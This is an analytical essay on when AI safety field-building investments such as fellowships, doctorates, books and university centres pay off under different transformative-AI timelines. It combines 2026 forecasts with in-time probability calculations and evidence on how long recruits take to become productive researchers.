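# When AI Safety Field-Building Pays Off Under Different AI Timelines

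## What field-building is and why its timing matters

AI safety field-building is work that increases the number, skill or organisation of the people who try to reduce the risks of advanced AI. These risks include AI systems pursuing goals their developers never intended and people using very capable systems maliciously. A field-builder might run an introductory course, pay for a doctorate, set up a laboratory or persuade an established professor to change subject. The Effective Altruism Forum, which has hosted much of the debate about this work, defines it slightly more loosely on its topic page *ai safety field building*, as anything aimed at growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety as an intellectual community.

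Direct work is the research, engineering or policy work that itself reduces the risk, such as testing a model for deception or drafting a rule on who must report a dangerous incident. It overlaps with field-building, since a senior researcher who supervises students does both. But field-building takes longer to reduce the risk. A good safety test is useful once somebody runs it, whereas a course is useful only once somebody who took it goes on to do direct work. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a profile by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that one hour of field-building may enable many hours of direct work. It gives the example of BlueDot Impact, a small team that has helped thousands of people learn about AI safety and look for jobs in it. However, advanced AI may arrive before those extra hours of direct work are done.

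How much of that future is left depends on when transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress, or by being able to take over if its goals turn out to be wrong. A timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive, strictly a probability distribution over years. Short timelines put the arrival within about three years, and long ones put it more than ten years away. Timelines can be compared with an investment's payoff horizon, which is the time from making the investment to getting most of its benefit.

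### Origins of the field

Very few people worked on AI safety in the early 2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. For about a decade, most of the work appeared on blogs, in philosophy journals and at small workshops, and most machine learning researchers ignored it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience in 2014. A year later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, used a donation from Elon Musk to give academics their first sizeable round of grants for AI safety research.

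Universities and companies came next. In 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, about sixteen years after Yudkowsky's institute began. The same year Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, most of them at Google and OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned the worry into problems that a machine learning student could work on. OpenAI and DeepMind built safety teams, and in 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Governments got involved last. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in late 2023, and the United States and several other countries followed. By 2025, more than a thousand people worked full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI, by 80,000 Hours' count.

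### The main kinds of investment

Field-building activities differ greatly in how long they take to produce results. The horizons in the table are order-of-magnitude estimates, counted from the decision to go ahead.

| Investment | Main result | Rough payoff horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend course | People who know the basic arguments and can decide whether to go further | Weeks for the decision, a year or more for useful work |
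| Three-month fellowship | A first supervised project, sometimes a job offer | Six months to two years |
| Doctorate | A researcher who can work independently | Six to ten years |
| Textbook | A common starting point for university courses | Three to ten years |
| University centre | Permanent posts, a steady supply of students, academic standing | Five to fifteen years |
| New subfield | Shared problems, journals or conferences, and a career path | Ten to twenty years, sometimes more |

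Slow investments take longer because they include the quick ones as steps. Someone has to write a textbook and lecturers have to adopt it before students can learn from it, and those students still have their training ahead of them. A university centre has to hire before it can teach, and its first doctoral students finish five or six years after that. These investments bring some benefit along the way, since doctoral students publish papers and a new centre can host a useful workshop in its first year, but most of the benefit comes late.

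A programme's payoff horizon also depends on who attends. After a weekend course, an experienced security engineer might be doing useful work on protecting AI models within months, while a first-year undergraduate on the same course might need most of a decade. An organiser who starts to worry about short timelines can therefore shorten the horizon by changing whom the programme admits, without changing the syllabus.

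A doctorate illustrates the timing problem. A student who starts in 2026 would graduate around 2032. If transformative AI arrives in 2040, that student will have had eight years as a trained researcher, enough to lead a group and perhaps see a first doctoral student through to graduation. If it arrives in 2028, the student will have had two years of training, most likely some courses and a first paper, and will still be four years from becoming an independent researcher. The funder has to decide in 2026 whether to pay for the doctorate, without knowing whether it will matter greatly, as in the first case, or perhaps little, as in the second.

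### Where forecasts stand in December 2026

Forecasters disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several events that people mean when they talk about timelines. They include the first system with some particular capability, the first large effect on the physical world, the point where AI has taken over AI research without human involvement, a visible takeover, and the "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These events could be weeks or years apart.

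The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has some of the shortest timelines. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) says a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive during 2027, assuming nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. The update defines this milestone roughly as the point where a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human team without any AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, the group's most bullish member had put even odds on the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029.

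They changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and it had unusually deep access to the company. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The forecasters estimated from these figures that AI was responsible for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

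The forecast relies heavily on one uncertain estimate, which outsiders cannot fully check because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The forecast also has other support. Extrapolating self-reports of how much AI speeds up work gives mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher, and extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research and development gives late 2027. Mowshowitz, who takes short timelines very seriously, still puts the probability of reaching the milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

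Someone who thinks the AI Futures Project's research milestone will arrive in 2027 could still reasonably expect transformative AI to come some years later. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon fully automate AI research from the claim that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Davidson updated strongly towards the first claim but only moderately towards the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

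METR's other November publication measures a trend and gives no arrival date, though it is often read as a timeline. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) track the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Overall, they find that the abilities that matter for AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The trend is usually summarized as a doubling time, the number of months the horizon takes to double.

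METR's time horizon trend looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. One plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only a little more than one doubling. Converting a time horizon into a date for transformative AI is harder, partly because transformative AI requires much more than coding. Even for fully automated coding, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to it, or whether any finite one would.

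*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a much later date from a survey of a standing panel. The panel consists of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records at predicting world events. Its members were asked when most of the panel would agree that a commercially available system meets a specific standard. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

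Strict wording explains only part of the gap with the AI Futures Project, and the rest is a real disagreement about the world. The phrase "every occupation" allows no exceptions, but AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks is about as demanding a milestone, setting aside cost and commercial release. One group gives it roughly even odds before 2028, while the other's central estimate is more than twenty years later.

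The panel may be underestimating AI progress, at least in the near term. It answered in April and May, before either METR publication. Its median expert expected the longest task that models complete 80% of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but by 8 May a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the last 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Errors about a software benchmark are weaker evidence about whether AI can do every office job by 2050, so they are a reason to move the panel's dates earlier but not to disregard them.

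Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gives the most direct forecast of transformative AI, meaning systems capable of taking over the world at a time when science and technology move twice as fast as before. In July 2026, Ord's median was 2038. Ord chose this milestone because it marks the deadline for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It is the right sort of milestone for field-builders because a recruit's work counts if it comes while humans can still change the outcome. The relevant date is therefore close to Mowshowitz's point of no return. An AI system that passed every professional benchmark but left people firmly in charge would not end their ability to change the outcome, while a system that took over AI research inside one company might end it before most of the public noticed.

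### What a median leaves out

A median is the year by which a forecaster thinks an event has an even chance of having happened, and it doesn't show how widely the probability is spread around that year. Ord's 80% interval runs from roughly three years to more than a hundred. If the remaining 20% is split evenly between the two ends, there is about a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives before a student who starts a doctorate in 2026 finishes the third year, and the same chance that it arrives after everyone now working on the problem is dead. Another forecaster could share Ord's median of 2038 but be almost certain that transformative AI will arrive between 2034 and 2042. Starting the doctorate is safe under that forecast but a gamble, though possibly a good one, under Ord's.

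The panel's headline year, 2050, also needs explaining, because it assumes that the milestone comes before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that and, if it does, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These are approximate because the figures are medians of separate answers. They leave about a one-in-five chance that the milestone comes within thirteen years, and the same chance that it does not come this century.

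A forecast's most likely year can also mislead, because it can differ from the median. The widely read scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) depicts superhuman AI arriving in the year its authors then considered most likely. Their medians were somewhat later, as happens when a distribution has a long right tail. In November 2025 they added a note to the page to keep readers from mistaking the most likely year for the median.

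Central estimates also move quickly. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, in which Ord argues for planning around the whole distribution, includes a graph of the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus. That forecast went from about 50 years until artificial general intelligence to about 5 years within a five-year window. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. That milestone is the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group's August update changed little, but its November update changed a great deal. At that quarterly pace, a student who starts a doctorate now will see more than twenty revisions before graduating, and some of them will probably move the estimates later.

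## Calculating whether an investment pays off in time

A funder who doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive can still calculate how much value a slow investment loses, on average, to the risk of finishing too late. The calculation needs a probability distribution over arrival dates and the investment's lag, which is the time before it starts to produce value. For now, we assume a doctorate has a lag of six years, as if students did nothing useful before graduating.

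### The in-time probability

Let S(t) be the probability that transformative AI has not arrived t years from now. It starts at 1 and can only fall. Suppose an investment delivers its whole benefit after a lag of L years, and that the benefit counts in full unless transformative AI comes first, in which case it counts for nothing. The investment's expected value is then the value it would have with no deadline multiplied by S(L), the in-time probability.

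The simplest forecast gives transformative AI the same chance of arriving in every year, as long as it has not arrived yet. If the median is M years away, S is a half after M years, a quarter after 2M years, and so on, which gives

S(L) = 2^(−L/M)

A two-year median corresponds to a 29% chance each year, and a twelve-year median to just under 6%. The twelve-year median matches Toby Ord's median of 2038, and the two-year median is close to, or slightly later than, the AI Futures Project's November forecast. The table applies both medians to some typical lags, and the last column averages the results for readers who find the two views equally plausible.

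| Investment | Lag | Value kept, two-year median | Value kept, twelve-year median | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short fellowship | 6 months | 84% | 97% | 91% |
| Book | 5 years | 18% | 75% | 46% |
| Doctorate | 6 years | 12.5% | 71% | 42% |
| University centre | 10 years | 3% | 56% | 30% |
| New subfield | 15 years | 0.6% | 42% | 21% |

These percentages leave out how valuable each investment would be with no deadline, so they can't settle which is best. With a two-year median, a doctorate keeps 12.5% of its value and a fellowship keeps 84%, so for the same cost the doctorate comes out ahead only if its value with no deadline is more than about 6.7 times the fellowship's. With a twelve-year median, 1.4 times is enough. Whether it is too late to start a doctorate therefore depends on how much better a doctorate is, as well as on AI timelines.

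### How long the benefit lasts

Few investments deliver everything at once. A new researcher is useful for years, and each of those years has its own chance of falling before the deadline. The fuller calculation multiplies each year's benefit by the probability that transformative AI has not arrived by then, and adds up the results:

value = b₁ × S(L + ½) + b₂ × S(L + 1½) + b₃ × S(L + 2½) + …

Here b₁ is the benefit in the first year after the lag, b₂ the benefit in the second, and so on. The halves place each year's benefit at the middle of that year.

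Suppose a doctoral graduate would do ten equally useful years of work if there were no deadline. With a twelve-year median, the sum comes to 5.4 years, or 54% of the full value. With a two-year median, it comes to about 0.35 years, or 3.5%. That 3.5% is much lower than the 12.5% probability of graduating in time because those who do graduate in time still get fewer than three useful years on average before transformative AI arrives.

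Someone who does ten years of equally useful work after a six-month fellowship can expect 7.4 of those years to come before AI arrives with the longer median, and 2.3 with the shorter. These figures are 1.4 and 6.7 times the doctoral graduate's, the same ratios as before. When the yearly chance of arrival is constant, the ratio between two investments whose benefits last equally long doesn't depend on how long they last.

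The AI timeline matters a great deal when one benefit lasts longer than the other. Suppose a donor can fund a research post for ten years or thirty, with the researcher starting immediately. With a median timeline of two years, the ten-year post yields an average of 2.8 years of work before transformative AI arrives and the thirty-year post yields 2.9, so the donor would pay for twenty more years and get about one more month of work. With a twelve-year median, the averages are 7.6 and 14.3 years, so the longer post is worth paying something extra for.

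### Why a single date misleads

To combine two forecasts, a funder should average the values calculated under each forecast, not the medians. With equal weight on each forecast, a doctorate keeps 42% of its value, and about 85% of that comes from the longer forecast. That share rises to 94% if the benefit lasts ten years. Averaging the two medians would give seven years and overstate the value a doctorate keeps, at 55%.

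Most of a doctorate's value comes from the longer view, so the exact length of the shorter one hardly matters. Cutting the shorter median from two years to one lowers the mixed figure from 42% to 36%. Cutting the weight on the longer view from a half to a quarter instead lowers it to 27%. A prospective student should therefore spend more time on whether the long forecasts are credible at all than on whether the short ones should be 2027 or 2028.

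Planning for the median alone also exaggerates small differences between projects. Under the mixed forecast, which has a median of about 4.3 years, a four-year project keeps 52% of its value and a five-year project keeps 46%. A funder who treated the median as the arrival date would regard the first as perfectly safe and the second as worthless.

A forecast with the right median but the wrong spread also misvalues investments, especially the slowest ones. A constant yearly chance with a median of 4.3 years would leave a fifteen-year project with 9% of its value, while the mixture leaves it with 21%. In the mixture, each year that passes without transformative AI is evidence for the longer view. After four such years, the weight on that view rises from 50% to 76%, so the chance of arrival in the following year falls. A constant yearly chance omits this update and so understates the chance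 that transformative AI arrives late.

The August forecasts from Lifland and colleagues are a real example of similar early dates with very different tails. They concern the automated coder, which should come before transformative AI, so they can't be used directly as S(t). Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead both give it a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027. Kokotajlo's median is November 2027, and Halstead's is 14 months later, in January 2029. But Kokotajlo reaches 90% in April 2030, while Halstead doesn't until January 2050. Eli Lifland's median is only a year later than Halstead's, but Lifland doesn't reach 90% until October 2070.

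Some of that spread comes from differences in how much forecasters trust a model. According to the AI Futures Project, Halstead's version of its model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. If the automated coder were the deadline, an investment that paid off in 2030 would keep 40% of its value instead of 30%. One that paid off in 2035 would keep 20% instead of a little over 10%, so this modest adjustment nearly doubles the value of the slower investment.

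Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it assumes there will be time beyond 2027, or if it fails with no fallback when the crucial events come later. The first test would rule out every new doctorate, however valuable, if a funder applied it to each investment separately. It makes more sense as a test of the funder's whole portfolio, where doctorates can be the part that needs more time.

### Ord's argument for slow projects

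Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, applies this reasoning to writing a book. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for it to come out, plus a year or more for it to have enough influence. Ord gives a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within those five years, so a new book keeps 80% of the value Ord would otherwise expect from it.

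Before writing *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's survival, Ord wondered whether artificial general intelligence was already too close for the book to help. There turned out to be time, and many people who now work on those risks have told Ord that the book inspired them. Ord later thought it was too late to write another, and now considers that argument weaker than it had seemed. This shows that a sensible person can think the deadline is closer than it is. But it is poor evidence about how likely a book is to pay off in time, because every book so far has come out before transformative AI, including any that were bad bets when their authors began.

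Ord also gives a reason for mixing forecasts. Well-informed people from different fields disagree about timelines, and no one person can fully judge the evidence from every field. Someone with a narrow forecast has to think it very unlikely that their equals see things more clearly, although Ord points out that this happens half the time. He suggests that one could do a lot worse than to blend the forecasts of three experts who disagree. This is a good argument for a wide distribution, but it leaves open how much weight each expert should get, and the value of a slow project is sensitive to those weights.

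More generally, Ord guesses that if someone's best career or project option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it will remain their best option about half the time once they take AI timelines into account. This is because people's best option is often several times better than their second best, so it can stay ahead even after a substantial discount.

Ord's own figures suggest that the deadline would change the answer less often than that. A straight line between Ord's 80% at five years and 50% at twelve gives about 59% at ten. An option with a lag of 5 to 10 years would then need to be only 1.25 to 1.7 times as good as one that paid off immediately. If the best options are often several times better, most of them should meet that threshold.

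Ord is more cautious because AI safety and governance are neglected. Fewer people work on them now than are likely to later, so direct work done today gets an extra multiplier, which Ord says in some cases matters more than the chance of finishing late. If, for illustration, direct work is worth twice as much now as it will be later, the slow option would have to be 2.5 to 3.4 times as good as direct work today. "About half the time" seems reasonable with a multiplier of about that size, but it is still a guess, and Ord offers no data on how people's best and second-best options compare. The 80% for a book is also a discount for lateness alone, so a would-be author who could be doing direct work today should expect the full comparison to be less favourable.

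### The same book under a shorter forecast

The result depends heavily on whose forecast is used. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that capability is the deadline, S(t) falls to 35–65% within about thirteen months. An investment with a longer lag can keep no more than that, so under this forecast a book cannot reach Ord's 80%, whatever happens after 2027.

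Those figures give the curve's value at only one date, and extending it requires an assumption about what happens if such AI hasn't arrived by the start of 2028. One option is to assume the same yearly chance from then on, in which case a five-year book keeps between 1% and 14% of its value. But if the milestone doesn't arrive in 2027, the forecasters will have learned that the evidence behind their November update was misleading, and they would probably move back towards their earlier views.

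Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, which Ord breaks down by presidential term, is one such view. It gave the same milestone a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. The chance that it doesn't arrive in the current term was therefore 72%, and the chance that it arrives in neither this term nor the next was 37%. So if the milestone hasn't arrived by January 2029, there is about a one in two chance that it won't arrive in the following four years either. Applying that ratio to the November figures leaves a five-year book with roughly 18–33% of its value, and a doctorate with slightly less. This estimate is rough, but more plausible than one that assumes a constant yearly chance.

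Quick investments also pay off less under this forecast. Someone who starts a six-month fellowship today will probably finish in time, but will then have only about seven months to work before 2028 begins.

All of these figures assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AI Futures Project noted in August that it had been unclear on this point, because its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns while some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming the opposite. It now forecasts what happens if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecast has a similar condition. That may be the most informative thing to forecast, but a funder needs the probability for the real world, in which governments or companies might intervene. If there were a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay transformative AI beyond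 five years, the book would keep roughly 34–47% of its value instead of 18–33%. Lifland and colleagues themselves call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and a slow investment is worth more if such a pause becomes more likely.

There are also good reasons to doubt the forecast itself and keep some weight on longer ones. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people reacted too strongly to METR's findings about Anthropic, which Tadepalli had largely endorsed in an earlier explainer. Like Davidson, Tadepalli treats automated AI research and superintelligence as separate questions, and notes that the need to collect data in other fields could delay superintelligence. Tadepalli also expects that extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI assistance does.

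Recent experience is a reason not to give AI company leaders' predictions too much weight. When Todd scored 18 months of predictions, these leaders were almost the only people who had mostly been too optimistic, though only slightly. Someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

If a funder gives equal weight to Ord's forecast and the November one, with the older tail attached, the book keeps about 53% of its value. Each additional ten percentage points of weight on the November forecast lowers that by about five points. So for someone who gives the November forecast at least as much weight as Ord's, a five-year project keeps between about a quarter and a half of its value. Ord's observation about best options applies even with this heavy discount, since a project three or four times better than the alternatives could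 still be worth more than they are.

Revised forecasts also change the answer. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records two of its forecasters' past median dates for artificial general intelligence. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 in January 2024 and the end of 2030 in January 2026. Assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival, a doctorate begun in January 2024 would have kept about 30% of its value, and one begun in January 2026 about 43%. Lifland's median moved from 2031 in April 2025 to the start of 2035 in January 2026, which raises the figure from 51% to 63%. Ten months later, the November forecast lowered it to well under a third.

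Swings of this size are a reason to prefer investments that a funder can stop. The calculation treats the whole cost as committed at the start, but a student two years into a doctorate can leave for a safety job if forecasts shorten, and a funder can pay for a new centre in stages. Being able to stop makes a slow investment safer than its in-time probability suggests, provided its early stages are useful by themselves.

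### Assumptions that bias the result

The calculation so far ignores any useful work done during a doctorate, which makes slow investments look worse than they are. Suppose each year of a doctorate yields a fifth as much useful work as a year after graduation. If the median time until transformative AI is two years, the six years of study contribute the equivalent of 0.5 years of post-graduation work on average before it arrives, more than the 0.35 years from the decade after graduation. If the median is twelve years, study contributes 1.0 years and the following decade 5.4. A student who expects transformative AI soon should therefore care most about what the doctorate allows them to work on in its first two or three years, and much less about the qualification.

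The calculation also gives no value to anything that happens after transformative AI arrives. This too counts against slow investments, since trained people might still be useful then. Ord expects plans that come to fruition after that point to be significantly disrupted, which is milder than worthless. If late work keeps a fraction r of its value, the investment as a whole keeps

S(L) + r × (1 − S(L))

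Setting r to 20% raises the share of its value that a doctorate keeps from 12.5% to 30% under a two-year median, and from 71% to 77% under a twelve-year median. The correction is larger when the original figure is lower, so a low probability of paying off in time is a weaker argument against an investment than it looks, unless there is reason to think that late work would be nearly useless.

The choice of deadline can bias the result in the opposite direction. Mowshowitz's point of no return could come before anyone agrees that transformative AI has arrived. A new safety method also protects nobody until an AI company adopts it, which takes time. If the real deadline is a year earlier than the forecast date, or the work needs an extra year to be used, the right figure is S(L + 1). For a doctorate, that lowers the figure from 12.5% to 9% with a two-year median and from 71% to 67% with a twelve-year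 median. Both corrections could apply at once, and on short timelines they could cancel much of the gain from counting partial progress.

Finally, lags vary from person to person, and using the average makes an investment look slightly worse than it is. If half the students took four years to become useful and the other half took eight, their average lag would still be six. With a two-year median, the faster half would keep 25% of their value and the slower half about 6%, so the group would keep about 16% instead of 12.5%. The faster half would account for four-fifths of that remaining value.

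## How long it takes a recruit to become a productive researcher

The calculations so far assumed a lag of six months for a short fellowship and six years for a doctorate. To measure a lag, we have to choose the event that starts it and the milestone that ends it. If we start when someone first hears about AI safety, a person who does so at 19, publishes a useful experiment at 22 and leads a research team at 30 has a lag of three years to the experiment or eleven years to leading a team.

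The pipeline lag is the time from a person's first recruitment to a stated milestone. The two milestones that matter most for planning are making a first useful contribution and becoming a research lead. A useful contribution is work that others can build on or act on, such as a published experiment or a software tool. A research lead can choose what a team should work on and supervise the people doing it. Recruits typically do some study, a supervised project and a first job along the way, although many skip a stage or take them in another order.

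### Leong's nineteen years

*Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* (Leong, 2022) estimated that a new local AI safety group would need nineteen years to have its full effect. The organisers spend two years developing a solid set of programmes and two more scaling them up. They or their successors then run the group for five years. Members take five years to become capable researchers, and then do five years of effective research. Leong noted that the total would be higher if people usually needed ten years to become effective. Leong worried that time might run out for movement building well before it ran out for technical research, and so thought would-be organisers should start soon.

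The nineteen years end when the last member to join has finished five years of research, but the first benefit comes much earlier. Leong assumes that the group's initial activities have some impact, so a member who joins at the beginning could be a capable researcher after five years. If nobody suitable joins until the programmes are solid, the first benefit comes after seven years, and if nobody suitable joins until the group has finished scaling up, it comes after nine.

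Suppose members join at a steady rate from the end of year four to the end of year nine. Research then begins after nine years, peaks after fourteen and stops after nineteen, so half of it comes within fourteen years. With a twelve-year median for transformative AI, a project whose benefit is spread this way would keep 45% of its value, compared with 33% if all the benefit came after nineteen years. With a two-year median, the project with the spread-out benefit would keep only about 1%.

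Only five of the nineteen years are the time a recruit takes to become productive. The rest is the time it takes to build and run an organisation, and an organiser who copies a group that already works can skip some of that work. If recruits needed one year instead of five, the total would fall only to fifteen years, but the first benefit could come after one to five years instead of five to nine.

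Some replies to Leong disputed how long recruits need to become productive. Thomas Woodside thought that recruiting undergraduates would not matter at all if artificial general intelligence was five years away, and that it might have nearly stopped being useful with ten years left. Woodside added that outreach to technology executives, policymakers and established machine learning researchers would have a different timetable. Aaron Scher agreed, and suggested that good arguments aimed at researchers could still be valuable in the last five years, especially if an alarming advance caused a panic that somebody needed to direct. Justis, another commenter, had the impression that many of the top safety researchers had done strong work almost right away, or after about a year of preparation.

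More than four years have passed since then, so we can partly check Woodside's claim. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (a large funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy), collects career histories from people whose work Asya thinks is high-impact. One of them, Max, was an undergraduate with practical machine learning skills who went to a small retreat in 2022. Somebody there offered Max a job as a teaching assistant at a machine learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. That job led to an internship at Redwood Research, a safety research nonprofit, and Max had a job offer by graduation. So "not at all" was too strong. But Asya chose these stories because they turned out well, so we can't infer from them how long a typical undergraduate takes.

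### Before the first supervised project

The time between first contact and a first serious project varies greatly. Marius Hobbhahn, another of the people in Asya's collection, received a copy of *Superintelligence* in the first week of university in 2015, then studied cognitive science, computer science and machine learning to prepare for safety work. Hobbhahn started safety research on the side in 2022, paused a doctorate in early 2023 to join MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, and afterwards founded Apollo Research to test AI systems for deception. That is about seven years from first contact to first safety research and about eight to leading an organisation, whereas counting from the fellowship would give a lag of months.

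People often forget to count these early years because a different organisation did the early work. In 2023 Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked each for the four most important influences on their career. A quarter named a university group and 2% named MATS. The gap is partly because MATS was still young and small, but it also fits a pattern in which fellowships train people whom someone else recruited.

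Introductory courses are short, but many people drop out of them. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, a student group in Atlanta, accepted more than 150 people onto its courses in the 2025–26 academic year. About half of the people on the technical course and 85% of those on the policy course were still attending at the end. More than 15 members went on to paid fellowships or full-time roles, but some of them may have joined in earlier years, so 15 out of 150 is not a reliable success rate.

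Most people who finished the course were not yet strong enough for a competitive fellowship, and few professors at the university worked on AI safety, so the organisers tried supervising six projects themselves. They expect two to lead to something publishable, and both took much longer than planned, mainly because everyone was short of time. They also ran study groups for about 40 people learning technical skills largely on their own, 2 of whom still work with the group. Part-time study with little supervision seems to be a slow way into research, at least for students with a full course load.

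Even well-prepared people may have to wait for a place. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and it made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the applicants, about 26%, had applied before. Each failed attempt adds at least a few months, which are left out of surveys that measure time from the start of the programme.

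More years in the field don't seem to make applicants much stronger. MATS compared applicants its mentors ranked for a place with those they didn't rank. If we pick one applicant at random from each group, the ranked one reports longer involvement with AI safety about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The difference may be small because applicants reported only the length of their involvement, so someone who read a few blog posts three years ago could give the same figure as someone who spent three years doing research. Still, the small difference is a reason to think that many people could get through this stage faster than they do.

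### From a supervised project to a first result

The evidence is much better for the period after a recruit starts a supervised project. At LASR Labs, supervised teams of three or four each write an academic-style paper in 13 weeks. LASR Labs says that NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. Pivotal's fellowship in London lasts nine weeks, and strong projects can get up to six months of further support. The main MATS programme lasted ten weeks in early 2024 and now lasts twelve.

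Ten weeks was often too short for a fellow to produce a publishable result. MATS followed up with 36 fellows who stayed for a four-month extension from April to July 2024. Almost all stayed because their research was gaining momentum but far from ready to publish. About 75% eventually published their results in some form, including blog posts and code. The initial ten weeks and the extension together lasted about six and a half months, close to the six-month lag the earlier calculations used for a short fellowship.

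That figure is probably optimistic for fellows in general. Only 18 of the 36 answered the follow-up. MATS had also selected those 36 from the 50 fellows who applied for the extension, based on their mentors' endorsements, their research plans and their success in finding independent funding.

A newer MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, gives some idea of how long fellows take to publish. It covered 123 alumni, grouped by their latest cohort. Of the 33 respondents from the newest cohort, including its extension, 12 (36%) had published something since the programme. In the previous cohort, which began the winter before, 22 of 30 (73%) had. The newest fellows had less time to publish, so their lower rate is not evidence that the fellowship was getting worse. If they follow the same path as their predecessors, the typical respondent publishes within about nine months of starting.

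Answering was voluntary, and MATS warns that this favours engaged and successful alumni. Its employment figures are also hard to use because they show 83–100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations, while the written summary gives 50–80% or more. The publication figures are more believable, though many of the older groups have only about ten respondents.

Publishing something is also a lenient test of usefulness. In MATS's 2024 survey of its earlier alumni, the most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much AI safety discussion takes place. Some such posts have been influential, but others have had few readers. A funder who cares about results that an AI company or government might use should add time to these figures.

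Most of these fellows had also done research before. MATS reports that 40% of the alumni who answered the 2024 survey had a master's degree and 20% a doctorate. According to the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd, applicants now effectively need some tangible research output to get in. Prior exposure to research is also common much earlier in the pipeline. In a comment on Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative's *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, the organisers estimate that fewer than about 5% of the new undergraduates who volunteer for research have had no exposure to technical research. So the six and a half months is how long someone with research experience takes to produce a safety result. A complete beginner would need longer, but these programmes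 admit too few of them for us to estimate how much longer.

### Finding a first job

A first result doesn't always lead quickly to a job. About five months after the 2024 extension, 61% of the 18 respondents to the MATS follow-up were working full time on AI safety, but many of them were doing independent research, as were a third of all respondents. At most three had found work at an established organisation, and another three had no job or funding. Most of the fellows had hoped to join a company building the most advanced AI, but MATS found no clear case of any of them doing so.

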